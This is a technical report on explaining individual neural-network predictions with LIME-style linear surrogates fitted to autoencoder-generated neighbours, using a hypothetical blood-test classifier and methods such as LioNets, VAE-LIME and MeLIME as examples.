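# Explaining one prediction of a neural network with autoencoder-generated neighbours and a linear surrogate

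## Local linear explanations and the need for neighbours

A local linear explanation accounts for one prediction of a trained model by giving each input feature a weight. The weight gives the direction and size of that feature's effect on the prediction for inputs close to the one in question. To obtain the weights, a program makes many artificial variants of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results. The weights therefore depend heavily on which variants the program makes. Since 2019, several research groups have made the variants with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into a short code and rebuilds the data from it. They expected these variants to resemble real data more closely and so produce better weights.

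Suppose a hospital has trained a neural network to estimate the probability of a blood disorder from twelve measurements of a blood sample. The network computes its output through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit known examples. Two of the measurements are haemoglobin, the concentration of the oxygen-carrying protein in grams per decilitre, and haematocrit, the percentage of the blood's volume that red cells occupy. For a patient with haemoglobin 10 and haematocrit 30, the network returns 0.42, and the doctor wants to know which measurements account for that number. Reading the network's weights won't help much, since there may be millions of them.

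In the rest of this report, *f* is the network and the instance, *x*, is the patient's row of measurements. The artificial variants of *x* are its neighbours, which together form the neighbourhood. The linear surrogate, *g*, is the linear model fitted to the network's outputs on these neighbours.

### Why a linear model can work near one input

A linear model gives each feature a single slope that holds everywhere, and networks rarely behave like that. Suppose that both too little and too much haemoglobin raise the probability of disorder, and that with the other measurements fixed the output follows the curve 0.1 + 0.02(h − 14)², where h is haemoglobin. A line fitted to patients spread evenly on both sides of 14 is flat, as if haemoglobin had no influence. But at the patient's value of 10, the curve has a slope of −0.16, so one more gram lowers the output by roughly 0.16. The tangent at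 that point gives 0.26 at h = 11, where the curve gives 0.28. At h = 14 the tangent gives −0.22, which isn't a valid probability, and the curve gives 0.10. For any smooth function, the tangent's error grows roughly with the square of the distance from the point.

Fidelity usually means how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's on a stated set of points, so it depends on which points are chosen. The line above has high fidelity between 9.5 and 10.5 but very poor fidelity between 8 and 20. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, asked only for local fidelity, meaning a match near the instance. They acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the network's output curves sharply even close to the instance.

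### LIME

That paper introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, and most of the autoencoder methods start from it. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only the model's outputs, not its internals. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME's variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that had cited LIME by January 2025.

LIME chooses its explanation by solving

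$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here *G* is the family of simple models on offer, 𝓛 measures how badly *g* imitates *f* around *x*, and Ω penalises complexity, for instance by ruling out more than K non-zero coefficients. With linear models, the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over the neighbours *z*:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

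The second formula is the proximity kernel, where *D* is a distance and σ is a width that the user sets. A neighbour at distance σ gets weight 0.37 and one at twice that distance gets 0.02, so remote neighbours hardly affect the fit. The surrogate works on *z′*, a simplified version of the neighbour made of zeros and ones. LIME makes neighbours by randomly deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and *z′* records which words or patches remain.

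Tables need another way of sampling, because "deleting" a haemoglobin value means nothing. According to the LIME software library's documentation, the program draws numerical features from a standard normal distribution and rescales them with each column's mean and standard deviation in the training data. By default, it generates 5,000 neighbours and fits them by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. It also divides each numerical column into quartiles by default. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed this case in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. For each feature, LIME picks one of the four bins with equal probability, then draws a value from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges. The simplified feature is 1 if the value falls in the same bin as the instance's and 0 otherwise. A coefficient for haemoglobin therefore gives the effect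 of being in the patient's quartile rather than in one of the other three, which is coarser than the effect of one more gram.

An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), gives some mathematical support for the idea that LIME picks up the right features in easy cases. It analyses a simplified tabular LIME and proves that when the model is linear, the surrogate's coefficients are on average proportional to the model's partial derivatives (its true slopes). It also shows that the surrogate's error at the instance does not in general shrink to zero, and that some settings of one parameter can make an important feature disappear from the explanation.

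LIME samples neighbours at random, so two runs on the same patient can also give different coefficients. Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone reruns the method or slightly alters the input. Larger samples reduce the differences between runs, but they don't fix badly chosen neighbours.

### What goes wrong with independent sampling

Haematocrit in per cent is normally about three times haemoglobin in grams per decilitre, since both reflect the quantity of red cells. Tabular LIME samples the two independently, and Garreau and von Luxburg point out that this removes even a strong correlation present in the training data. If the two measurements were perfectly correlated, every real patient would have both in the same quartile, but LIME would put them in the same quartile only a quarter of the time. One neighbour in eight would have one measurement in its lowest quartile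 and the other in its highest, which would mean a high volume of red cells with little haemoglobin, or the reverse.

The network has an output for such rows all the same. But nothing in training held that output to anything sensible, and the surrogate has to fit it along with the rest. How much this matters can be read from a formula that Garreau and von Luxburg derive for a very wide kernel, one that weights all neighbours about equally. With four bins, each coefficient tends to

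$$\beta_j = \tfrac{4}{3}\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{feature } j \text{ in the instance's bin}] - \mathbb{E}[f]\bigr)$$

Both averages run over all the samples, impossible ones included.

At its default settings, the kernel does little to discount distant neighbours, so the explanation is only loosely local. The squared distance is the number of features whose bin differs from the instance's, and a neighbour with k differing features gets a weight of exp(−k/(2ν²)). Garreau and von Luxburg give the default ν as √(0.75d) for d features, which makes 2ν² = 18 for a patient with twelve measurements. A neighbour that shares no bin with the patient still gets a weight of 0.51, about half that of a perfect match. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, give the default as 0.75√d, which would lower the weight to 0.41.

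Laugel and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to separate two interlocking crescents of points in two dimensions, then used LIME to explain three predictions in different places. The forest's boundary between the classes ran in a different direction near each of the three, but LIME's lines all had much the same slope, close to that of the overall division between the crescents. A narrower kernel corrected most of this, raising the average agreement with the forest around each instance from 0.89 to 0.96. On a credit dataset, it raised agreement only from 0.67 to 0.70, while drawing the samples around the nearest stretch of boundary raised it to 0.85, so placing samples well seems to work better than reweighting badly placed ones.

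Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem of neighbours in empty space in *MeLIME*. They scattered 10,000 points along a spiral and trained a network to predict, from a point's two coordinates, the length of the spiral up to that point. The network's R² on held-out points was 0.999, where 1 is perfect. At the point (0, 8), the spiral runs almost horizontally. As it moves outwards, its first coordinate falls about eight times as fast as its second rises, so the first should dominate the explanation, with a negative sign. LIME gave high importance to the second coordinate because its samples landed between the arms of the spiral, where there were no training data and spiral length has no meaning. When Botari and colleagues instead drew neighbours close to nearby training points, the linear model put the weight on the first coordinate, with the right sign. This toy example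 is favourable to the method because all the data lie on a thin curve. Correlated blood values are also concentrated in a small part of the space, but in more dimensions and with more scatter.

Weighting neighbours by raw distance can also favour unrealistic ones. Suppose the patient has haemoglobin 10 and haematocrit 30, and there are two candidate neighbours. The first has 14 and 42, which are healthy values. The second has 10 and 42, a combination that almost never occurs in blood. If the standard deviations are 1.5 and 4.5, the first neighbour is 3.8 standard units from the patient and the second is only 2.7, so a kernel based on Euclidean (straight-line) distance would give the second more weight.

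The mismatch is worse in images. Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) note in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* that shifting an object slightly or changing the light alters many pixel values, though a viewer sees no important change.

The distance between two inputs can also differ from the distance between their representations inside the network. In *LioNets*, Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2021) trained a small network on six features. For one instance, LIME produced a neighbour at Euclidean distance 0.38, mostly because the second feature had changed from 0 to 0.35. In the penultimate layer, the last before the output, the two were almost the same, at (−0.17, 0.41, 0.03, 0.08) and (−0.17, 0.41, 0.02, 0.08). Such a neighbour still has some use because it shows that this change has little effect, but a kernel on the inputs would treat it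 as further from the instance than it is in the penultimate layer.

One remedy for the correlation problem is to use real patients instead of artificial neighbours. Lecture slides from SLDS LMU, a statistics group in Munich, list this option but add that it works only with enough data near the instance. With twelve measurements, there may be few patients who resemble this one in all of them. Shankaranarayana and Runje (2019), in *ALIME*, also object that a network can memorise its training examples, so its outputs on them may be a bad guide to its outputs for new patients. Ideally, the neighbours would be new rows that preserve the correlations in the existing data.

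### Autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of two networks that are trained together. The encoder *E* turns an input into a code, usually a shorter list of numbers, and the decoder *D* turns the code back into an input. The space of possible codes is called the latent space. Training minimises the reconstruction error, for example ‖x − D(E(x))‖², over the data. When the code is shorter than the input, the networks must use regularities in the data to reconstruct the input well.

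If the data contained only haemoglobin and haematocrit, the code could be a single number. Real patients lie near the line on which haematocrit is three times haemoglobin, so the code need only record the position along that line. If code 10 decodes to a haemoglobin of 10 and a haematocrit of 30, then code 10.5 decodes to (10.5, 31.5), and no code decodes to (10, 42). A small change to the code changes both measurements together, as they change in patients. The line is a simple case of a data manifold, the lower-dimensional region near which real data lie.

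Shankaranarayana and Runje use a denoising autoencoder. They add a little Gaussian noise to each training row and train the network to return the clean row. Copying the input is not enough for this task, so the encoder has to learn which variation belongs to the data and which is noise.

Neither kind is a dependable generator. Their training concerns only the codes of actual data, and as Schockaert, Macher and Schmitz (2020), in *VAE-LIME*, explain, nothing in it regulates the rest of the latent space. A code that falls between those of two patients may decode to nonsense. A variational autoencoder (VAE) addresses this by encoding each input as a normal distribution, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every dimension of the code. During training the decoder receives a code *z* drawn at random from that distribution. The loss has two terms:

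$$\underbrace{\lVert x - D(z)\rVert^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}} \; + \; \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\bigr)}_{\text{distance from a standard normal}}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For each dimension of the code it is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. The divergence is 4.5 if the encoder places an input far out, at μ = 3 with σ = 1, and about 1.8 if it keeps μ at 0 but shrinks the distribution almost to a point, with σ = 0.1.

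The reconstruction error and the KL term have opposing effects. If the VAE were trained only on the reconstruction error, the encoder would shrink every distribution and push them all apart, leaving gaps between the codes as in an ordinary autoencoder. The KL term alone would make the encoder give every input the same code, so the decoder would have no information about which input to reconstruct. When both terms are used, the distributions of similar inputs overlap, and the decoder learns to return plausible outputs across the whole region around the origin.

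Vlassopoulos and colleagues also conclude that Euclidean distance is a suitable measure of similarity between codes, because the codes together follow roughly a standard normal distribution. This is a reasonable working assumption, but the normal distribution does not guarantee it. A decoder can stretch one part of the latent space more than another, so that equal steps in the code produce unequal changes in the decoded input.

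### The procedure

Putting an autoencoder into LIME's scheme gives a procedure of six steps.

1. Encode the instance: z = E(x).
2. Vary the code many times, for instance by adding random noise, to get codes z₁, …, z_N near z.
3. Decode each varied code into a neighbour: xᵢ = D(zᵢ).
4. Query the network for its output on each neighbour: yᵢ = f(xᵢ).
5. Fit the linear surrogate *g* to the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), usually with larger weights for neighbours whose codes lie closer to z.
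6. Read the coefficients of *g* as the influence of each feature on the prediction.

The method uses the network being explained only in step 4, unless that network also produces the code. The surrogate uses the decoded inputs because the doctor could not interpret a coefficient for "dimension 3 of the code".

*LioNets* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2019) follows all six steps, using the network's own penultimate layer as the code and a separately trained decoder to map the code back to the input. In VAE-LIME, Schockaert and colleagues follow the same steps with a VAE to explain predictions of the temperature of hot metal from a blast furnace. MeLIME offers four generators, one of which is a VAE. It follows the six steps when Botari and colleagues pair the VAE with a linear surrogate, as they did for images of handwritten digits.

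Two other methods use only part of the procedure. In ALIME, Shankaranarayana and Runje draw Gaussian samples in the input space, as LIME does. They use the autoencoder's encoder but not its decoder, selecting and weighting the samples by distance between codes. In decision boundary approximation (DBA), Vlassopoulos and colleagues vary codes around the nearest point where the predicted class changes. They fit the surrogate to attributes that users have annotated, such as whether a face is smiling, instead of the input features. Their version for tabular data does not use an autoencoder.

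## Training the encoder and decoder

VAE-LIME, DBA and the VAE version of MeLIME train an autoencoder separately from the network *f*, while LioNets takes its encoder from *f* itself. This choice determines which inputs count as similar and how much of the instance remains after encoding and decoding.

### A separate autoencoder

A separate autoencoder learns from inputs alone, without labels or access to the layers of *f*, so a hospital could train one on its blood samples and use it to explain a neural network and later a random forest. It doesn't need the rows on which *f* was trained either. Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, train an autoencoder on texts from the same domain as the classifier's training texts and note that the two sets need not overlap.

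Cai and colleagues want such an autoencoder to reconstruct its inputs well and to give similar inputs nearby codes. Similarity here depends only on the input data, so two patients get nearby codes if their twelve measurements are alike, even if *f* returns very different outputs for them. The reconstruction error also weights each feature by its size, not by its relevance to *f*. If a network for reading scans relies on one faint spot, an autoencoder can blur the spot away while barely increasing its training loss.

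*An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data* (2025) raises a related objection to two methods that search a VAE's latent space for counterfactuals, which are altered inputs with a different prediction. In these methods, the classifier only evaluates the decoder's outputs and doesn't help shape the latent space, which the paper suggests may lower the quality of the counterfactuals. This is plausible, but the size of the effect probably depends on how closely the classes follow the main variation in the data.

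### The network as its own encoder

To build LioNets, Mollas and colleagues train *f* as usual, copy it and remove the copy's output layer. They freeze the remaining layers and attach a decoder, which they train to reconstruct the original input from the penultimate layer's values, called the code. Freezing the layers ensures that training the decoder does not change the codes *f* computes. In a later experiment on spam text messages, the input has 1,000 numbers and the code has 500.

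For a classifier with two classes, the output layer usually computes

$$f(x) = s\bigl(w \cdot E(x) + b\bigr)$$

where *w* and *b* are the layer's weights and *s* is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The prediction depends on the input only through the code, so two inputs with the same code always get the same prediction. Variation that has no effect on the code cannot separate two neighbours in the latent space, however large it looks in the data.

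The method works only for neural networks, and only for someone who has access to their layers. If the hospital retrains its network, it also has to train a new decoder.

### Why the decoder is hard to train

In 2019 Mollas and colleagues called the decoder the most difficult stage of the method. They later attributed the difficulty to the network's weight matrices, which are usually not square and therefore have no inverse, so the decoder has to learn an approximate one. For example, if a layer turns six numbers into four, there are always at least two independent directions in which the inputs can change without changing the outputs. Non-linear layers discard more information. A max-pooling layer, for instance, keeps the largest value a filter produces anywhere in a sentence but drops its position.

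An ordinary autoencoder also compresses its input, but its encoder learns to keep the information the decoder needs for reconstruction. The frozen layers of *f* were trained only for prediction, so they did not have to keep information that is useful only for reconstruction.

The haemoglobin curve from the previous section, 0.1 + 0.02(h − 14)², gives an extreme case. Patients with haemoglobin 10 and 18 both get 0.42, so a deep network could merge them before its penultimate layer and give them the same code. The decoder output that minimises squared error is then the average of all the inputs that share the code, which is 14 if the two kinds of patient are equally common. The network's prediction at 14 is 0.10, so the decoded input can get a very different prediction from the original 0.42, even though the code determines the original prediction exactly.

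The toy network of Mollas and colleagues comes close to this, since it gave two inputs 0.38 apart codes that differed by only 0.01. If a decoder returned the same output for both codes, the triangle inequality implies that its error would be at least 0.19 for one of the inputs. To reconstruct both well, it would have to turn a change of 0.01 in the code into a change of 0.38 in the reconstruction, which would make it very sensitive to small changes in the code.

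The toy decoder reconstructed another instance well. It returned (0.28, 0.39, 0.43, 0.19, 0.68, 0.91) for an original of (0.28, 0.35, 0.41, 0.19, 0.66, 0.94), a Euclidean error of about 0.06.

Mollas and colleagues also mention building the autoencoder first and taking the predictor's layers from it. The code would then keep the information that reconstruction needs. But this only works for a network that hasn't been built yet. A hospital that wants to explain the network it already uses would have to replace it.

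### How reconstruction error moves the neighbourhood

The decoder maps the unperturbed code of *x* to D(E(x)), so the neighbours surround that point instead of *x*. The input-output pairs used to fit the surrogate are still correct, because the method queries *f* on the decoded inputs.

How much this can change the prediction depends on how steep *f* is. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs:

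$$|f(a) - f(b)| \le L\,\lVert a - b\rVert \quad \text{for all } a, b$$

Setting a = x and b = D(E(x)) gives

$$|f(x) - f(D(E(x)))| \le L\,\lVert x - D(E(x))\rVert$$

Between haemoglobin 8 and 20, the curve is steepest at 20, with a slope of 0.24, so L = 0.24 on that range. If the decoder returns 10.5 for a patient with 10, the prediction can move by at most 0.12. It moves by 0.075, from 0.42 to 0.345.

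The coefficients also change, and the bound above doesn't cover them. The slope is −0.16 at 10 and −0.14 at 10.5. If the gradient of *f* has a Lipschitz constant M, it changes by at most M‖x − D(E(x))‖ between x and D(E(x)). Here M is 0.04, so the slope can change by at most 0.02, which is how much it changes in this example. If a network curves sharply, its slopes at x and D(E(x)) can be quite different even when its predictions are almost the same.

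For real networks, the bound on the prediction is mostly of theoretical use. The smallest valid L is hard to compute for a large network, and multiplying the layers' individual constants usually gives a value far too large to be useful. With L = 10 and a reconstruction error of 0.05, the bound is 0.5, half the range of a probability. Running *f* on both *x* and D(E(x)) and comparing the outputs is much easier.

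With LioNets' encoder there is a second bound, since *f* depends on its input only through the code. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼, so

$$|f(x) - f(D(E(x)))| \le \tfrac{1}{4}\,\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert E(x) - E(D(E(x)))\rVert$$

A decoder can therefore reconstruct an input with large errors and still leave the prediction intact, as long as the reconstruction has nearly the same code as the original. The losses that Mollas and colleagues list for training decoders compare inputs rather than codes, so they don't directly penalize differences between codes.

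*An explanation method for Siamese neural networks* (2019) gives an example of the problem. A Siamese network compares two inputs by passing both through the same layers. The method uses an autoencoder to turn its explanation back into an image. It works on several handwritten digits, but for one image of a 2, the reconstruction differs greatly from the original and the explanation is wrong.

### The cost of a regular latent space

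Cai and colleagues reject VAEs for text because the KL term increases the reconstruction error. They instead use a denoising adversarial autoencoder, which learns to restore original texts from corrupted ones. Many VAEs put a weight β on the KL term. *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes this weight as trading reconstruction accuracy against regularity of the latent space.

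The effect can be worked out for one feature. Suppose the VAE sees only haemoglobin, standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and normally distributed, and suppose the encoder and decoder are both linear. The encoder produces *ax* plus noise and the decoder multiplies the result by a constant *c*. Minimising the squared error plus β times the KL term gives *ac* = 1 − β/2 for β below 2, so without noise

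$$D(E(x)) = \left(1 - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\right) x$$

With β = 1, every patient's decoded value is halfway between their own value and the average. If the mean is 14 and the standard deviation is 1.5, the patient with haemoglobin 10 decodes to 12. The network outputs 0.18 at 12, compared with 0.42 at 10, and the slope is −0.08, half the true slope. With β = 0.1, the patient decodes to 10.2 and the slope is about −0.15. At β = 2 or more, the code carries no information and every patient decodes to 14.

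Real VAEs usually do better than this, because one dimension of the code can encode several correlated features. If haematocrit is perfectly correlated with haemoglobin and shares the code, then with β = 1 both move only a quarter of the way to their means. But the error is still towards the mean, and it is largest for unusual inputs, which are often the ones people most want explained.

### How well LioNets' decoders reconstruct

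For the spam experiment, Mollas and colleagues represent each message by TF-IDF values for 1,000 vocabulary words. A word's value increases with its frequency in the message and its rarity in other messages, and is zero if the word isn't in the message. The decoder's mean absolute error was 0.0020 on training messages and 0.0024 on test messages.

These errors look tiny, but almost all the numbers are zero to begin with. The test messages they explained had about 10.7 non-zero values on average. Consider a decoder that ignores its input and always returns zeros. Its error on a message is the sum of the message's values divided by 1,000. If the vector has unit length, meaning that its squared values add up to 1, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality *k* non-zero values add up to at most √k:

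$$\frac{1}{1000}\sum_j |x_j| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{10.7}}{1000} \;\approx\; 0.0033$$

Scikit-learn's `TfidfVectorizer`, a common tool for computing TF-IDF values, scales each vector to unit length by default. If Mollas and colleagues kept that default, their decoder's test error was at best about 27% lower than that of a decoder that outputs only zeros.

The decoded messages show that the decoder is still much better than an empty output. Mean absolute error is a poor measure for such sparse data, because correctly predicting the many zeros keeps it low. The decoder returned one short test message exactly. For a longer one with thirteen distinct words, it kept nine, lost "each", "even", "never" and "reason", and inserted "for", "it" and "the". In a training message it inserted "not". A message that has lost "never" or gained "not" is not a safe centre for a neighbourhood.

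A 2022 revision, which Mollas and colleagues published in *Applied Intelligence* in 2023, adds a more relevant check. It compares the network's predictions on original and decoded inputs. For classifiers, it uses a weighted F1 score, which is 100% when all the predicted classes agree.

| Task | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Spam messages (F1) | 99.67% | 97.04% |
| Hate speech (F1) | 99.37% | 99.00% |
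| Whether a jet engine needs maintenance (F1) | 99.35% | 99.64% |
| Remaining life of a jet engine (R²) | 0.9951 | 0.9894 |

The spam figure is well above chance. About 13% of the messages are spam, so the score would be about 80% if the network classed every decoded message as legitimate. But agreement on the class is only weak evidence of how much decoding changes the probability. In one example from Mollas and colleagues, removing the word "Congrats" lowers the probability of spam from 10.27% to 10.15%. Decoding could shift the probability by many times that amount without changing the class.

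The engine results are stronger evidence. Each input has 50 readings from each of 14 simulated sensors, and the R² for remaining life compares predicted numbers, not just classes. An R² of 0.9894 means the typical discrepancy is about a tenth of the standard deviation of the predictions. Mollas and colleagues found it easy to build decoders for TF-IDF values and time series by roughly inverting the network's architecture. Decoders took much more experimentation for text represented as word embeddings, which turn each word into a list of numbers and keep the word order.

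The hate-speech network of Mollas and colleagues takes embeddings as input. The dataset has only 998 comments, and in the 2021 version they trained the decoder on both the training and test comments. That version shows two test comments that the decoder reconstructed perfectly, but they aren't evidence of how well it would reconstruct new comments. In one of them, a marker for words outside the 500-word vocabulary had also replaced half the words.

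The revised version doubles the vocabulary and adds about 3,000 sentences from another hate-speech dataset. The decoder now returns the same comment with one word missing, another repeated and the order changed. The 99% agreement on hate speech is possible despite the visibly garbled text because the decoded comment only has to resemble the original in its code.

The hate-speech decoder also garbled the neighbours. It shifted words around, and if a word occurred twice it often dropped only one occurrence, so some words of the original comment remained in every neighbour. The surrogate therefore could not learn the effect of removing those words. To fix this, Mollas and colleagues added LIME-style neighbours, each made by deleting one word from the original.

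The 2019 experiments suggest that decoding can move the neighbours a long way. For one hate-speech comment, Mollas and colleagues report a distance of 0.22 between the comment and its neighbours in the latent space, and 0.76 after decoding. LIME's neighbours were 0.40 from the comment in the input space. Mollas and colleagues had expected neighbours from the latent space to be further away in the input space. However, some of the 0.76 may be reconstruction error, which affects every decoded neighbour. The distance from *x* to D(E(x)) would show how much, but they report only the distances to the neighbours.

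### Label stability

Pixel error means little for images, so Vlassopoulos and colleagues measure label stability, the share of inputs that keep their predicted class after a VAE encodes and decodes them. They consider it hopeless to explain a decision boundary with a VAE whose reconstruction of the instance falls on the wrong side of that boundary.

The test used artificial pictures of flowers, which a program drew from five parameters such as petal length and colour. A network learned to sort the flowers into two classes with 98.75% accuracy. When a VAE trained in the usual way encoded and decoded the test flowers, only 74% kept their class. The classes were almost equal in size, so a decoder that returned random flowers would have preserved the class about 50% of the time.

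To improve on this, Vlassopoulos and colleagues first added a term to the VAE's loss that penalised changes in the network's class probability *c*:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|c(x_i) - c(D(E(x_i)))\bigr|$$

The extra term made the latent space less linear, which matters for DBA because it fits linear models there. So they went back to the standard loss, computed the quantity above on held-out data after each pass through the training set, and kept the version of the VAE with the lowest value. Label stability on the flowers rose to 90%. This method lets *f* influence a separate autoencoder with little extra computation, but the chosen VAE is then specific to one classifier.

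On CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, the network separated smiling women from everyone else. For this dataset, the VAE was also trained with a loss on features from a pre-trained image network. Label stability was 91%.

Vlassopoulos and colleagues then evaluated DBA on 50 flowers and 30 faces, all chosen from the images that had kept their class after reconstruction. Their accuracy figures for the flowers therefore apply to about nine images in ten. The other tenth is unlikely to be a random sample. By the Lipschitz bound, an image is certain to keep its class if L‖x − D(E(x))‖ is smaller than |c(x) − 0.5|, the margin by which the network chose that class, so the images that change class have narrow margins or poor reconstructions. People have particular reason to question decisions with narrow margins.

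Label stability is a minimum requirement, since an image whose probability moves from 0.51 to 0.99 still counts as stable. A user can check it for the instance being explained with two queries to the network and discard the explanation if the class changes.

### Moving the centre back

One correction needs no further training. The reconstruction residual, x − D(E(x)), is the part of the instance that the decoder failed to return, and a program can add it to every neighbour:

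$$x_i = D(z_i) + \bigl(x - D(E(x))\bigr)$$

When zᵢ equals E(x), the result is exactly *x*. For the patient whose haemoglobin of 10 decodes to 12, the residual is −2, so decoded neighbours at 11.7 and 12.3 move to 9.7 and 10.3. The surrogate then estimates a slope near −0.16 instead of −0.08. Every neighbour gets the same shift, so the differences between neighbours don't change.

The shifted neighbours may no longer be realistic, though, because the residual can move them away from the data the decoder placed them near. This problem is worst for text. In the thirteen-word message, the residual would restore "never" and "reason" by adding the same weight for them to every neighbour. If the decoder never produces these words itself, they don't vary and the surrogate can't estimate their effects. If the decoder had already dropped the spurious "for" from a neighbour, the residual would give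 that neighbour a negative amount of the word, which no real message has. The correction suits blood values or sensor readings better.

Another option is to run an optimiser from E(x), adjusting *z* to minimise ‖x − D(z)‖, and keep the new code only if the error falls. In the one-feature VAE with β = 1, the encoder gives the patient a code of about −1.9, while the code that decodes to exactly 10 is about −3.8. During training, only about one code in ten thousand falls that far from zero in either direction. The decoder in this linear example works just as well there, but a non-linear decoder will have been trained on almost no codes in that region and may return implausible neighbours.

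ALIME never decodes its samples, so reconstruction error cannot displace them, but they are only as realistic as Gaussian noise can make them.

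## Drawing and weighting neighbours in latent space

After the encoder produces a code for the instance, the user has to choose how far to move the code and in which directions. Tiny steps produce neighbours that all get nearly the same prediction, while large steps produce neighbours for which the network behaves differently than it does near the instance. Methods differ in how they weight the neighbours, and some don't sample around the instance at all.

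### Noise around the code

The 2019 version of LioNets uses no random numbers. Mollas and colleagues changed one value of the code at a time, multiplying it by 0, ¼, ½, 2 or 4:

$$z' = (z_1, \dots, m\,z_j, \dots, z_k), \qquad m \in \{0, \tfrac14, \tfrac12, 2, 4\}$$

A code of *k* values therefore gives 5k neighbours, which are the same on every run. For one instance, the toy network with four penultimate values produces the code (−0.20, 0.25, −0.03, 0.21), which gives 20 neighbours. The second value becomes 0, 0.06, 0.13, 0.50 or 1.00. The third stays between −0.12 and 0, even if that position in the code varies widely across inputs, because the size of each step depends only on the size of the value. Under this rule, a value can't change sign, and a zero stays zero. Zeros are common in networks with ReLU units, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative.

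In 2021 Mollas and colleagues called the resulting distribution of neighbours "strange" and replaced the multipliers with random noise. For each value of the code, the new rule makes three neighbours:

$$z_j' = \min\bigl(\max(z_j + \varepsilon,\, a_j),\, b_j\bigr), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(0, (c\,\sigma_j)^2\bigr), \qquad c \in \{\tfrac12, 1, 2\}$$

Here σⱼ, *aⱼ* and *bⱼ* are the standard deviation, minimum and maximum of that value over the training inputs. If the user wants more than 3k neighbours, the program makes the rest by adding the weakest noise to a random subset of the values at once.

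The spam network's code has 500 values. A neighbourhood of 2,000, the smallest size that Mollas and colleagues recommend, would contain 1,500 neighbours with one changed value and 500 with many. The noise on each value in the second group is weak, but the total change is large. If about half the values change and all have the same σ, the typical distance from the original code is √250 × σ/2, or about 7.9σ, whereas the strongest noise on a single value typically moves the code by only 2σ.

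The formula above follows the prose description of the method. The printed pseudocode instead draws ε from a normal distribution centred on the value's training mean, and Mollas and colleagues print the same line in their 2022 revision. If the released program follows the pseudocode, the neighbourhood moves away from the instance. For example, the code from the first section that equals haemoglobin has a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so the patient's 10 would become 24 on average. If the highest value in the training data were 18, clipping would set nearly every neighbour to 18, where the network's output rises with haemoglobin instead of falling. The shift would be much smaller in a layer whose values average close to zero. With ReLU units the averages can't be negative, so any shift would be upwards.

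This is probably a slip in the pseudocode, which has another in the part that changes many values at once. That part reuses the value left over from the end of the previous loop instead of looking up the current value of each dimension. The 2022 revision also calls the process deterministic and says it gives the same explanation every time. That was true of the multipliers, but Gaussian noise gives the same neighbours twice only if the program fixes its random seed.

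VAE-LIME changes all the values of the code together. Schockaert and colleagues draw *N* codes from

$$z_i \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(E(x),\, \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_1^2, \dots, \sigma_k^2)\bigr)$$

where E(x) is the mean that the encoder assigns to the instance. The user chooses *N* and a spread for every dimension. These spreads are separate from the standard deviations that the VAE's encoder produces, so the user can make the neighbourhood as narrow as desired. The number of dimensions also affects how local it is. With the same spread σ in every dimension, a typical neighbour is 3.2σ from the instance in a 10-dimensional latent space and 10σ away in a 100-dimensional one.

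MeLIME's VAE generator, VAEGen, uses uniform noise instead. Botari and colleagues describe it as

$$z^* \sim q(z \mid x), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-r, r)^k, \qquad x_{\text{new}} \sim p(x \mid z^* + \varepsilon)$$

where *q* is the encoder's distribution for the instance and *p* is the decoder's distribution for a given code. The noise fills a box of half-width *r*. Most of a box's volume is near its surface when there are many dimensions: with ten, only one draw in 1,024 has every coordinate within r/2 of the centre.

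According to the pseudocode, the generator encodes the instance again for each neighbour, so the centre of the box is random. The user therefore can't shrink the neighbourhood below a minimum size by reducing *r*. In the one-feature VAE with β = 1 from the previous section, the encoder's standard deviation is 0.71, which decodes to 0.75 grams of haemoglobin. The neighbours would still vary by about that much with *r* at zero. Using the encoder's mean every time, as VAE-LIME does, would remove the problem.

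Another of MeLIME's generators replaces the VAE with principal component analysis, which acts as a linear encoder and decoder. It finds training rows whose codes lie within *r* of the instance's code, picks one at random, adds Gaussian noise to its code and decodes the result. The neighbours therefore follow the density of real data near the instance. If no training rows lie within *r*, this generator cannot produce neighbours, whereas VAEGen returns them for any instance.

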